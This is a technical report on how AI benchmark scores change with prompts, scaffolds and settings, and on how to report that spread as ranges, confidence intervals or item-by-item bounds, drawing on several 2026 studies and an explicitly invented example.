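# Intervals, probability boxes and belief structures for AI scores that depend on prompts and scaffolds

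## What an AI score depends on

Developers, governments and independent testers measure what an AI model can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks. The model's score is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. Companies use scores to choose which system to buy, researchers use them to track progress, and some safety policies take effect once a score passes a threshold. People usually quote the score as a single number next to the model's name, but the same model can score quite differently if someone changes the instructions it receives or, for longer tasks, the software that runs tools on its behalf.

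An evaluator who knows that a score depends on the prompt and scaffold can report this in two broad ways. The evaluator can average over the alternative set-ups, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one, or state bounds that hold whichever set-up matters. The simplest bound is an interval, which gives a lowest and a highest score. Probability boxes and Dempster–Shafer structures are more detailed and can also express partial knowledge about how likely the different scores are. Which form is most useful to a reader depends on where the uncertainty in a score comes from, and that depends on how the score is produced.

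### From task to score

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Testing one requires tasks, a prompt (the text the model receives) and a scoring rule that marks each output as a success or a failure. A multiple-choice question requires little else. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), lists the decisions involved: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs.

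A task that takes many steps, such as repairing a fault in a large program, also needs a scaffold, the software around the model that manages its context, tools and steps. Many people call it a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, standing instructions, a catalogue of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a reply, which the scaffold reads as a final answer, a request to use a tool, or a garbled string. The scaffold runs any requested tool, deals with errors and adds the result to the record. It condenses the record when it grows too long, and stops after some number of steps. Whoever wrote the scaffold chose how it does all of this. At each step the model receives only the text that the scaffold passes to it, so it retains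 nothing from earlier steps unless the scaffold includes it again.

A score also depends on the test settings. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, though outputs can vary even at temperature zero because of how the provider's servers batch requests. Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The tester may leave the developer's safeguards on or switch them off. The scoring rule may count a task as solved if a single attempt succeeds, if most of several attempts do, or if at least one of several does, and these rules measure different things.

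A configuration is one prompt, one scaffold and their settings, as run. The boundary between model and configuration is partly a convention. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls the model and scaffold together the system, which is common, but it counts one language model at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models. In this report, reasoning effort is part of the configuration.

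### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator runs one model on the same 200 tasks with each of three scaffolds, A, B and C, and keeps everything else fixed. A policy attaches consequences to a success-rate threshold of 60%.

| Scaffold (invented data) | Tasks solved | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 of 200 | 42% | 3.5 points | 35% to 49% |
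| B | 110 of 200 | 55% | 3.5 points | 48% to 62% |
| C | 132 of 200 | 66% | 3.3 points | 59% to 73% |

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the test with a fresh draw of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With a score $s$ on $n$ independent tasks,

$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}.$$

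For scaffold A, the standard error is the square root of 0.42 × 0.58 / 200, which is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This assumes that the errors are normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for 200 tasks and scores in the middle of the scale.

Luck in the draw of tasks does not plausibly explain the 24-point gap between A and C. The gap is about seven times the standard error of either score, but the difference between the scores has its own standard error. If the evaluator treats the two runs as unrelated, that error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, here 4.8 points, and the gap is five times that. Since both scaffolds faced the same tasks, the evaluator can get a more precise estimate by comparing them task by task. Miller shows that the error of the difference shrinks when the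 two sets of results correlate; with a correlation of 0.5, it would fall to about 3.4 points.

This holds only if the 200 tasks are independent. Tasks often come in families, such as several questions about one passage of text, and then 200 tasks carry less information than 200 independent ones would. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the errors in the invented example tripled, the gap between A and C would be less than two standard errors on the unpaired comparison and no longer decisive. From here on, the tasks in the example are treated as independent.

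Evaluators have not always calculated error bars. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. Error bars are useful in the invented example, where they show that neither B nor C is clearly above or below 60%. But each error bar applies to only one row of the table, and the reader's larger difficulty is having three rows to interpret.

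### What more tasks can settle

Sampling error is the part of a score due to which tasks the evaluator happened to draw and how the model's random outputs fell. Miller separates these two components. If $x$ is the model's average success on a task over many attempts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its results around that average when it attempts the task again, the variance of the overall score is

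$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}.$$

Repeating each task reduces the second term but not the first. Miller considers a case where task difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the model always fails to tasks it always solves. In that case, four attempts per task halve the variance, and repetition can remove at most two thirds of it. With the same spread of difficulty, four attempts in the invented example would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to about 2.5, and further attempts could not reduce it below about 2. Adding tasks reduces both terms. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error for A would be 1.1 points.

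How much of this error matters depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark (a published set of test tasks) from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Someone who cares only about these 200 tasks can ignore the error from sampling questions, and so needs a narrower margin than someone who wants to generalise. A percentage is therefore ambiguous unless the report says which accuracy it measures, even before considering scaffolds.

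As the number of tasks grows without limit, the three standard errors go to zero. If the scores stay the same, the evaluator then knows very precisely that the model solves 42% of such tasks with A, 55% with B and 66% with C. But the 24-point gap between A and C remains, and the evaluator is no closer to knowing which score to compare with the threshold.

Hardy and colleagues make the same point with real data, about rankings of models rather than single scores. They analysed nine benchmarks of multi-step tasks and estimated a reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation relevant to a ranking that would persist under other tasks and scaffolds like those tested. For $n$ tasks and $k$ scaffolds it is

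$$R = \frac{L}{L + P/n + Q/k + U/(nk)},$$

where $L$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $P$ is the variance that comes from some models suiting some tasks, $Q$ the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds, and $U$ the remainder. Adding tasks wipes out every term divided by $n$. The term $Q/k$ stays. On a web-navigation benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the estimated reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it to 0.153. Rankings of fixed model-and-scaffold systems, by contrast, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 across the nine benchmarks.

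The individual figures deserve some caution because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which the authors say is too few to estimate every scaffold component precisely. The calculation also treats scaffolds as draws from a population, which is a kind of weighting. But whatever the estimates are, a quantity that is not divided by $n$ will not shrink as $n$ grows.

### Rival simulations and rival scaffolds

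Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, divide uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty, or variability, is real variation in the world, such as the slightly different lengths of parts from a production line. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is a lack of knowledge about something that has a definite value. They point out that the same fact can fall under either heading, depending on the question. If the question is about the length of one particular part, the uncertainty is epistemic, because there is a single true answer that nobody knows until somebody measures it. If it is about the length of any part from that line, the uncertainty is aleatory, and the answer is a probability distribution.

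Some of the ignorance is about the form of the simulation itself. Two competent engineers may describe the same structure with different assumptions and get different answers, and neither can be sure whose assumptions are right. This is called model-form uncertainty, where "model" means a mathematical description of a physical system, not an AI model. For a steel building frame, *Quantifying Model Selection Uncertainty in Structural Analysis* reports substantial disagreement between simulations, which grew as the simulated earthquakes became stronger. Climate science has the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), several dozen groups each run one or more versions of their own climate simulation, and the spread between the results gives some idea of how much the choices about a simulation's form matter.

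Scaffolds present a similar problem. In both cases, several structurally different set-ups are defensible, there is no agreed way to choose between them, and running any one of them more times does not help. An evaluator can reasonably borrow the term "model-form uncertainty" for cases where it is unclear which configuration a score should describe.

But the analogy is imperfect, because rival simulations describe the same reality. A truss bears its load in one way, so if two simulations of it disagree, at least one is wrong. Measurement can often show which is closer, and *A Detailed Assessment of Model Form Uncertainty in a Load-Carrying Truss Structure* uses experimental measurements to do this. Scaffolds A, B and C, by contrast, each form a different working system when joined to the model, and each system has its own true score. A true score of 42% for one is compatible with a true score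 of 66% for another. No experiment could show that A was mistaken, because a scaffold doesn't describe anything. Information about which scaffolds people will use, or a decision about which system the policy should cover, would remove the uncertainty.

When several simulations aim at one true value, averaging them may partly cancel their errors. Averages of climate simulations have sometimes matched the past climate better than the individual simulations did on average. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that algebra alone may explain this, because the squared error of an average can never exceed the average of the squared errors. Scaffolds have no common true value around which errors could cancel. An average of 42, 55 and 66 is the success rate of a mixture of systems, and it describes something real only if people use that mixture.

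### Three questions for one score

Much of the confusion goes away once the evaluator decides what the score is for. Three questions are common, and the same invented data bear on each differently.

The narrowest question is how a particular deployed system performs. A hospital that plans to run the model with scaffold B needs only the score for B. Model-form uncertainty no longer applies, so the answer is 55%, give or take 7 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that people read the same agent score as a property of the model, the benchmark or the deployed agent, and that only the last of these is currently well defined.

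A regulator may instead want to know how the model performs over ordinary use, by everybody who uses it. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks that test conditions approximate conditions of use where that is practical, but use is seldom uniform. If shares $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ of the relevant work go through the three scaffolds, and all three meet the same kind of tasks, the answer is

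$$42w_A + 55w_B + 66w_C,$$

which can take any value from 42 to 66. With the shares in hand, the differences between scaffolds are variability in Roy and Oberkampf's sense, like the lengths of the machined parts. Without them, the evaluator is ignorant of a quantity that does have a definite value.

Safety testers often ask what the model can do at its best, because someone who wants to misuse it may work hard on the scaffold. The poor result with A is therefore not reassuring. The relevant figure is C's 66%, and even that is only a lower bound on the model's best performance, since a fourth scaffold might do better. It also probably overstates C's own performance slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. This is one reason the Network's guidance is to tune prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. The analogy with rival simulations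 works somewhat better here, because there is a single quantity of interest, the best score any scaffold can get from the model, and each scaffold's score is either equal to it or too low, apart from sampling error.

For the first purpose, the score is below the 60% threshold if the scaffold is B, though within sampling error of it. For the second, there is no verdict until somebody supplies the shares. For the third, the score is above the threshold, also by a narrow margin. These results don't contradict one another because they are answers to different questions, but any one of them is misleading if the evaluator publishes it without stating the question.

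### Weighting or bounding

Even when the question is clear, the evaluator often lacks the information to answer it. A regulator who asks about ordinary use may have no records of which scaffolds people run, and next year's scaffolds may not exist yet. The evaluator then has to choose how to represent this ignorance. Roy and Oberkampf use an interval, with no judgement about which values inside it are more likely. They note that a Bayesian would use a probability distribution, which expresses how strongly the analyst believes in each value. For scaffolds, the Bayesian option means weighting each configuration and averaging the scores, even if the weights record only a judgement.

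Climate researchers have argued over this choice for years without settling it. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, for the finding that no universal and robust method exists for weighting a set of forecasts from different simulations. The paper describes a proposal to treat the problem as one of partial identification, in which the evidence narrows the answer to a set of values rather than a single value, and to make policy with a decision rule that needs no weights.

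With the invented data, weighting produces a single figure that a policymaker can compare with the 60% threshold, but whether that figure is above or below the threshold depends on weights that the test did not supply. Bounding needs no weights, but it produces a range from 42% to 66%, which includes the threshold and so doesn't settle which side the score is on.

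## How far scores move when only the prompt or scaffold changes

Leaderboards suggest that real models can show gaps as large as the one between 42% and 66%. Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which one model had very different scores under two scaffolds. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults to repair in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 points apart. But these cases were picked to support a thesis, so they are weak evidence of the typical gap. Estimating that requires choosing the models and tasks in advance, then varying the scaffold or prompt. Several researchers did this in 2026 and found gaps in capability scores from under one point to 28 points.

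### General-assistant questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same questions with each of three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, allowed three attempts at each, and publicly registered the hypotheses before collecting any data. Every model ran with its reasoning mode off.

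The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In planner-actor-rater, the same model plans, acts on the plan and then checks the answer. The cycle repeats if the check fails. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out in response to a fresh prompt.

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. Each level has two columns because a software fault cut some runs short, and Starace analysed the data both ways.

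| Model | Level 1, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 1, faulty runs dropped | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2, faulty runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap, for Opus 4.7 on Level 2, is 28 points if the faulty runs are excluded and 14 if they count as wrong. During the study, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, and 314 runs of Claude models ended early. On Level 2, the fault hit 43 of Opus's 258 runs with planner-actor-rater and none of its runs with ReAct. Opus answered correctly in 180 runs with planner-actor-rater, which is 84% of the 215 runs without the fault or 70% of all 258. With ReAct,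 it answered correctly in 144 of 258 runs, or 56%.

The lost runs should count as failures if the question is how the system performed as run, because an operator with the same software would have met the same fault. Dropping them is better for estimating what the model can do with a working scaffold, but this assumes that the lost runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. That is doubtful, because the fault tended to occur where the software had condensed the record and removed earlier web addresses. Such runs are probably long, and their questions may be harder than average. Without any assumption about the 43 lost runs, the gap can only be placed between 14 points (if all would have failed) and 31 points (if all would have succeeded).

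The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that keeps its state between steps, but no text editor. The other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Comparing either of them with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the arrangement of the steps. Starace points out that only the comparison between the other two scaffolds isolates the arrangement. On Level 2, with faulty runs dropped, those two differ by 1 point for Opus, 26 for Haiku and 11 for Gemini. For Sonnet and GPT-5.5 they differ by about 4 points, which is within sampling error. So almost all of Opus's 28-point difference is between ReAct and the other two, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of it comes from the tools. It is still a difference between scaffolds, since a scaffold includes its tools, but it is weak evidence that planning and checking helped Opus.

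A small gap between the best and worst scores may be only noise. The gap can't be negative, so its interval will nearly always exclude zero, even when the scaffold makes no difference. Starace calls GPT-5.5's result on Level 2 borderline because the 95% interval for its gap, 2 to 13 points, excludes zero. But the intervals for the three differences between pairs of scaffolds all include zero, so there is no clear evidence that the scaffold mattered for GPT-5.5.

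Noise is a much bigger problem with few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67% on 15 tasks depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. The noise from running each task only once was about 13 points, so the paper presents the figures as estimates and does not test whether the scaffolds differ.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, from Haiku (the least capable) to Opus, this held on Level 1 with faulty runs dropped, where the gaps between scaffolds were 25, 13 and 3 points, but not on Level 2, where they were 26, 22 and 28. One explanation Starace considers is a ceiling effect. Opus scored above 80% with every scaffold on Level 1, which left less room for a good scaffold to help than on Level 2. If that is right, the width of a range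 depends on how hard the tasks are for the model, and ranges need not narrow as models improve if evaluators also move to harder tasks.

It is also hard to predict which scaffold will do best. Planner-then-executor was Gemini's best scaffold at both levels and Haiku's worst at both.

### Safety scores and missing answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. It scores 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks. The benchmarks test for social bias, common misconceptions, badly calibrated refusals (such as refusing harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed). Each benchmark's score is the share of responses that are of the desired kind. Gringras compared a direct prompt with three scaffolds: ReAct; a multi-agent scaffold,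 in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer; and map-reduce, which splits the question into parts.

| Set-up | Pooled score | Change from direct prompt | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

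Gringras had decided beforehand to treat any change within 2 points as equivalent to no change, and on the pooled data ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed that test. This is good evidence that a scaffold need not change a model's average safety score. The ReAct result is less surprising than it sounds, because the scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool. This happened in about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had data, and the other runs were close to direct prompts.

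The pooled equivalence also hides gains and losses. With the multi-agent scaffold, Llama 4 gained 3.8 points across the benchmarks and GPT-5.2 lost 3.9. Single benchmarks showed larger differences, including an 11.9-point loss for GPT-5.2 on the bias questions. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the 2-point margin.

Map-reduce on the sycophancy questions is the extreme case. The share of Opus 4.6's answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across the five models with usable data was 0.4 points, so a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that map-reduce made no difference to sycophancy in these two models.

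Much of the damage that map-reduce did elsewhere seems to come from withholding answer options from some of the model calls. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. The scaffold has the model divide the question into sub-questions, sends each one to a separate call of the model (a "worker"), and has the model combine the replies into an answer. The final call receives the original question with its answer options, but the workers mostly don't. Gringras logged the text of 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the first step, but in only 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs to the workers. The workers were mostly answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to options they hadn't received.

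To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 acceptably with a direct prompt and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 acceptably, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers (91%). The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and 0% for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so restoring them was not the only change. Still, the results make it likely that the lost options explain a good part of the decline for most of these models, and unlikely that the models themselves had become less safe.

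This means that a scaffold can change a score by changing the prompt. Gringras therefore also varied the question format directly, using 220 items that each had a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Scores on the open-ended versions were 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, 5.7 higher for misconceptions and 4.8 higher for bias, but 9.2 points lower for MMLU, a test of general knowledge included as a comparison. An automatic rule marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model marked the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the combined effect of format and marking.

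Another experiment comes closer to changing only the prompt. Gringras ran 300 bias questions and 300 misconception questions through a fixed chain of four calls and varied how forcefully the instructions asked the model to review its answer. Every model scored lower on the bias questions under the most aggressive instructions than under the mildest, with drops ranging from 1 point for Opus 4.6 to 23 points for Mistral Large 2. The losses were concentrated on questions where the passage contained the answer, and under aggressive instructions the models more often replied that the answer could not be determined. On the misconception questions, a similarly aggressive review raised every model's score by 1 to 12 points. Gringras presents these results as descriptive and did not run the statistical tests registered for them. Though rough, the figures show that a few sentences of instructions can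 move a score about as far as a change of scaffold.

Gringras also estimated how dependable a single composite safety score would be, using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. The coefficient, which is on the same scale as the reliability that Hardy and colleagues estimated for rankings, was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on one composite score. That is fair, but the interval is so wide that the composite might be quite reliable, so the estimate does not show that safety scores are unreliable.

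### Coding tasks near the ceiling

The main contrary evidence comes from coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected an existing benchmark of software tasks and ran three models on all 642 tasks with three scaffolds. One scaffold offers the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

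| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

The scaffold barely affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but it had a much larger effect on Kimi K3's token use. Kimi K3 processed 1.3 million tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure usage) per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. Dan and colleagues also attributed 32% of the variance in whether a run solved its task to the task, 2.7% to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold, and most of the rest to variation from run to run.

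These results are convincing for strong models on tasks they can nearly always solve. At 96%, a better scaffold can add at most 4 points. On the paper's Hard split of 51 tasks, which models had tended to fail, Inkling solved 21 tasks with Pi, 29 with mini-swe-agent and 32 with OpenCode. Its scores therefore ranged from 41% to 63%, almost as wide a range as in the invented example. With so few tasks, the 22-point gap is only a little more than twice its standard error if the runs are treated as unrelated, so it is suggestive at best. GLM-5.3 still varied by only one task on the Hard split, and Kimi K3 by four.

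All three models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters. The strongest proprietary models in the study, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each ran with a single scaffold, so the comparison does not show how much their scores would move with a different one.

### Why a small share of variance can hide a large gap

Share of variance is a poor guide to how far a score can move, so a scaffold that explains 0.3% of the variance is not necessarily negligible. Gringras reports a similar share, 0.5%, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

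The outcome of one run is a success or a failure. If the success rate is $p$, the variance of that outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. If the scaffold accounts for a share $v$ of this variance, then the standard deviation of the success rates across scaffolds is

$$\sqrt{v\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $v = 0.005$ and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.00125, or about 3.5 percentage points. If the scores from three scaffolds had that standard deviation, the best and worst would differ by 7.5 to 8.7 points, depending on the middle score. A gap that large could easily determine whether a model falls above or below a policy threshold.

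The invented example shows the same thing more starkly. The scores of 42%, 55% and 66% average 54.3%, so the total variance of a single outcome is 0.543 × 0.457, or 0.248. The variance among the three scores is 0.0096. The scaffold therefore explains less than 4% of the total variance, even though changing it moves the score by 24 points.

The scaffold accounts for only 0.29% of the variance in a single outcome because single outcomes are so noisy. In the data of Dan and colleagues, the task and run-to-run variation together account for 97% of that variance. Averaging the score over 642 freshly drawn tasks would reduce their contribution to 97% divided by 642, or 0.15%, but the scaffold's would stay at 0.29%, about twice as much.

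The same share corresponds to a smaller gap when scores are near the ceiling. The average success rate in the coding comparison was about 94%, where a share of 0.29% gives a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. This agrees with the published scores, which were 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2% for the three scaffolds when averaged over the three models. Those scores show that the scaffold's effect in that study was small on average, which the 0.29% share alone would not have established.

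The scaffold's share also counts only the score changes that all the models have in common. When one model gains from a scaffold and another loses, as with Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 under map-reduce, the changes cancel in the average and appear separately as an interaction between model and scaffold. Estimating a scaffold's effect on a particular model requires the interaction as well.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

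For some purposes, such as choosing which product to buy, knowing which system is better may be enough. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings are easier to predict than scores. The study aimed to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting the full results from them. It covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

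In the most relevant test, Ndzomga selected the tasks and fitted the predictions without any data from one scaffold, then predicted the results of the systems that used it. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The predicted scores accounted for only 65% of the variation in the actual scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga held out one system at a time regardless of its scaffold. These figures use the best task-selection method for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods tried, the correlation was 0.87 and the predictions accounted for 50% of the variation. The rankings may have been easier to predict than the scores because an unfamiliar scaffold shifts all scores by a similar amount, which would make the predicted scores wrong without changing the order.

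Ndzomga ranked systems, each a model with its own scaffold, and predicted each system's rank from its actual results on the selected tasks. Those results already included the scaffold's effect, so the study did not test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. The finding fits well with the contrast that Hardy and colleagues found between rankings of fixed systems and rankings of models.

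Changing the scaffold or the format can narrow the gap between systems or reverse their order. On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 38 points with a direct prompt but by only 2 points with map-reduce. In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57% of the time in the multiple-choice version, compared with 42% for Opus 4.6. In the open-ended version, GPT-5.2 resisted 60% of the time and Opus 4.6 75%. Even a stable ranking would not establish whether a system meets a fixed threshold, such as success on 60% of tasks.

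### Realistic widths

The width to expect depends mostly on how much room the tasks leave for scores to differ. If a capable model already solves about 95% of the tasks, a range of 1 or 2 points over ordinary scaffolds is realistic, and the choice between them depends mainly on cost. On Starace's easier questions, the median gap across the five models was 6 or 7 points, depending on how the faulty runs are counted. On the harder questions, the median was 14 or 22 points, and the gaps for individual models ranged from 6 to 28. The 24-point range in the invented example is therefore wide but plausible for multi-step tasks that a model solves about half the time.

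Scores on safety questions that need only one answer move less, as long as the scaffold passes on the whole question. In Gringras's data, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold changed each model's pooled score by less than 4 points, though some scores on single benchmarks changed by around 10 points. Scores can move much more if the scaffold drops part of the question, as when DeepSeek V3.2 lost 38 points on the misconception questions under map-reduce.

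All of these widths come from three or four set-ups that the researchers chose, mostly simple or default versions. Sampling noise makes the observed gaps somewhat too wide, but adding another scaffold could only extend the range, and one carefully tuned for a single model might extend it a lot. The widths also don't transfer reliably between models, even within one family, as Starace found with Opus and Haiku when comparing the two scaffolds with matching tools. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold on the benchmark in question. This is often enough to reveal that a score is fragile, although a small difference between two scaffolds would not prove that it is robust.

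## What a range of scores means

An evaluator who has run a model in several configurations can summarise the results by giving the lowest score and the highest. If $K$ is the set of configurations and $s_c$ is the score in configuration $c$, the range over configurations is

$$\left[\min_{c \in K} s_c,\ \max_{c \in K} s_c\right].$$

In the invented example, $K$ contains scaffolds A, B and C, and the range is 42% to 66%. The range doesn't include probabilities, so a reader can't infer that 54% is more likely than 43%, or that another scaffold would probably score within the range. Apart from sampling error, the range bounds the success rate in ordinary use, however people divide the same kind of work among the three scaffolds.

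### Ranges and confidence intervals

A range and a confidence interval are easy to confuse because both are written as two numbers with "to" between them. B's 95% confidence interval, 48% to 62%, describes the error in measuring a single configuration. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new tasks and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain B's true score. The range describes how much the score varies between configurations.

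More tasks would narrow B's interval but would not close the gap between A and C. Running a fourth scaffold would not change B's interval, and the range would either stay the same or widen.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models, gives error bars that cover uncertainty from sampling but not from the choice of scaffold. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. According to METR (2026), the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so an estimate of two hours is compatible with one hour or four. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the estimate many times on random resamples of the results. Adding tasks helps, and METR's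 *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports much tighter intervals for recent models after the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. But resampling runs that all used one scaffold can't show how the model would have scored with another.

A report can cover both kinds of uncertainty by extending the range out to the confidence limits. In the invented example, the range would run from 35%, the lower limit for A, to 73%, the upper limit for C. Such an interval contains all three true scores at least 95% of the time. It can miss a score at the low end only if the lower limit for the truly worst scaffold is too high, and at the high end only if the upper limit for the truly best one is too low. Each happens about 2.5% of the time.

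### Taking the worst and best variant for each item

Evaluators sometimes publish a much wider range, calculated one test item at a time. The item-by-item range counts an item at the low end only if the model succeeds with every variant of the prompt or scaffold, and at the high end if it succeeds with any of them. Let $x_{ic}$ be 1 if the model succeeds on item $i$ with variant $c$, and 0 if it fails. With $n$ items, the two ends are

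$$\text{Low} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{c} x_{ic}, \qquad \text{High} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{c} x_{ic}.$$

This range always contains the range over the same configurations. For any item $i$ and any variant $c$,

$$\min_{c'} x_{ic'} \le x_{ic} \le \max_{c'} x_{ic'}.$$

Averaging over the items turns the middle term into the variant's score $s_c$, so $\text{Low} \le s_c \le \text{High}$ for every variant, including the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring ones. The lowest score equals $\text{Low}$ only if every item the model solves with the lowest-scoring variant is one it also solves with all the others. The highest score equals $\text{High}$ only if the model solves, with the highest-scoring variant, every item it solves with any variant.

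How much wider the item-by-item range is depends on the overlap between the solved tasks, which the three scores alone don't determine. The same invented scores of 84, 110 and 132 out of 200 are compatible with all of these:

| Overlap between scaffolds (invented data) | Solved with all three | Solved with at least one | Item-by-item range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task solved with A is also solved with B, and every task solved with B also with C | 84 | 132 | 42% to 66% |
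| Success with one scaffold is unrelated to success with another | about 30 | about 182 | 15% to 91% |
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 200 | 0% to 100% |

The middle row comes from multiplying. The chance of success with all three is 0.42 × 0.55 × 0.66, or 15%, and the chance of failure with all three is 0.58 × 0.45 × 0.34, or 9%.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports GPT-4o's results on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which the model deals with a simulated customer. GPT-4o completed 10 tasks (67%) with a scaffold called tool-calling and six (40%) with one called react. It completed six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with react, so it completed four with both scaffolds and 12 with at least one. The item-by-item range for these two scaffolds is therefore 27% to 80%.

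It is possible that no configuration scores near either end of the range. Reaching the high end requires knowing which variant to use for each item, which is realistic if success is easy to recognise. For example, a programmer can try three scaffolds on a bug and keep whichever repair passes the tests, and an attacker who needs one working exploit can do much the same. The low end is the share of items on which the model succeeds whichever variant it gets. This is useful to someone who can't control how customers word their requests and wants to know how many would succeed even with an unlucky wording. It isn't the score that a customer with an unlucky way of writing would see.

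### Twenty rewordings of each problem

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a tool named BenchDrift to calculate a range for each item on a large scale. One language model rewords each benchmark problem, and a second checks that the correct answer has not changed. The model under test answers the original problem and every rewording that passes the check, and a third language model marks the answers. Some rewordings just make the request more polite. Others swap the names, retell the problem as it might come up in the work of a chef or a farmer, or break it into a series of smaller questions.

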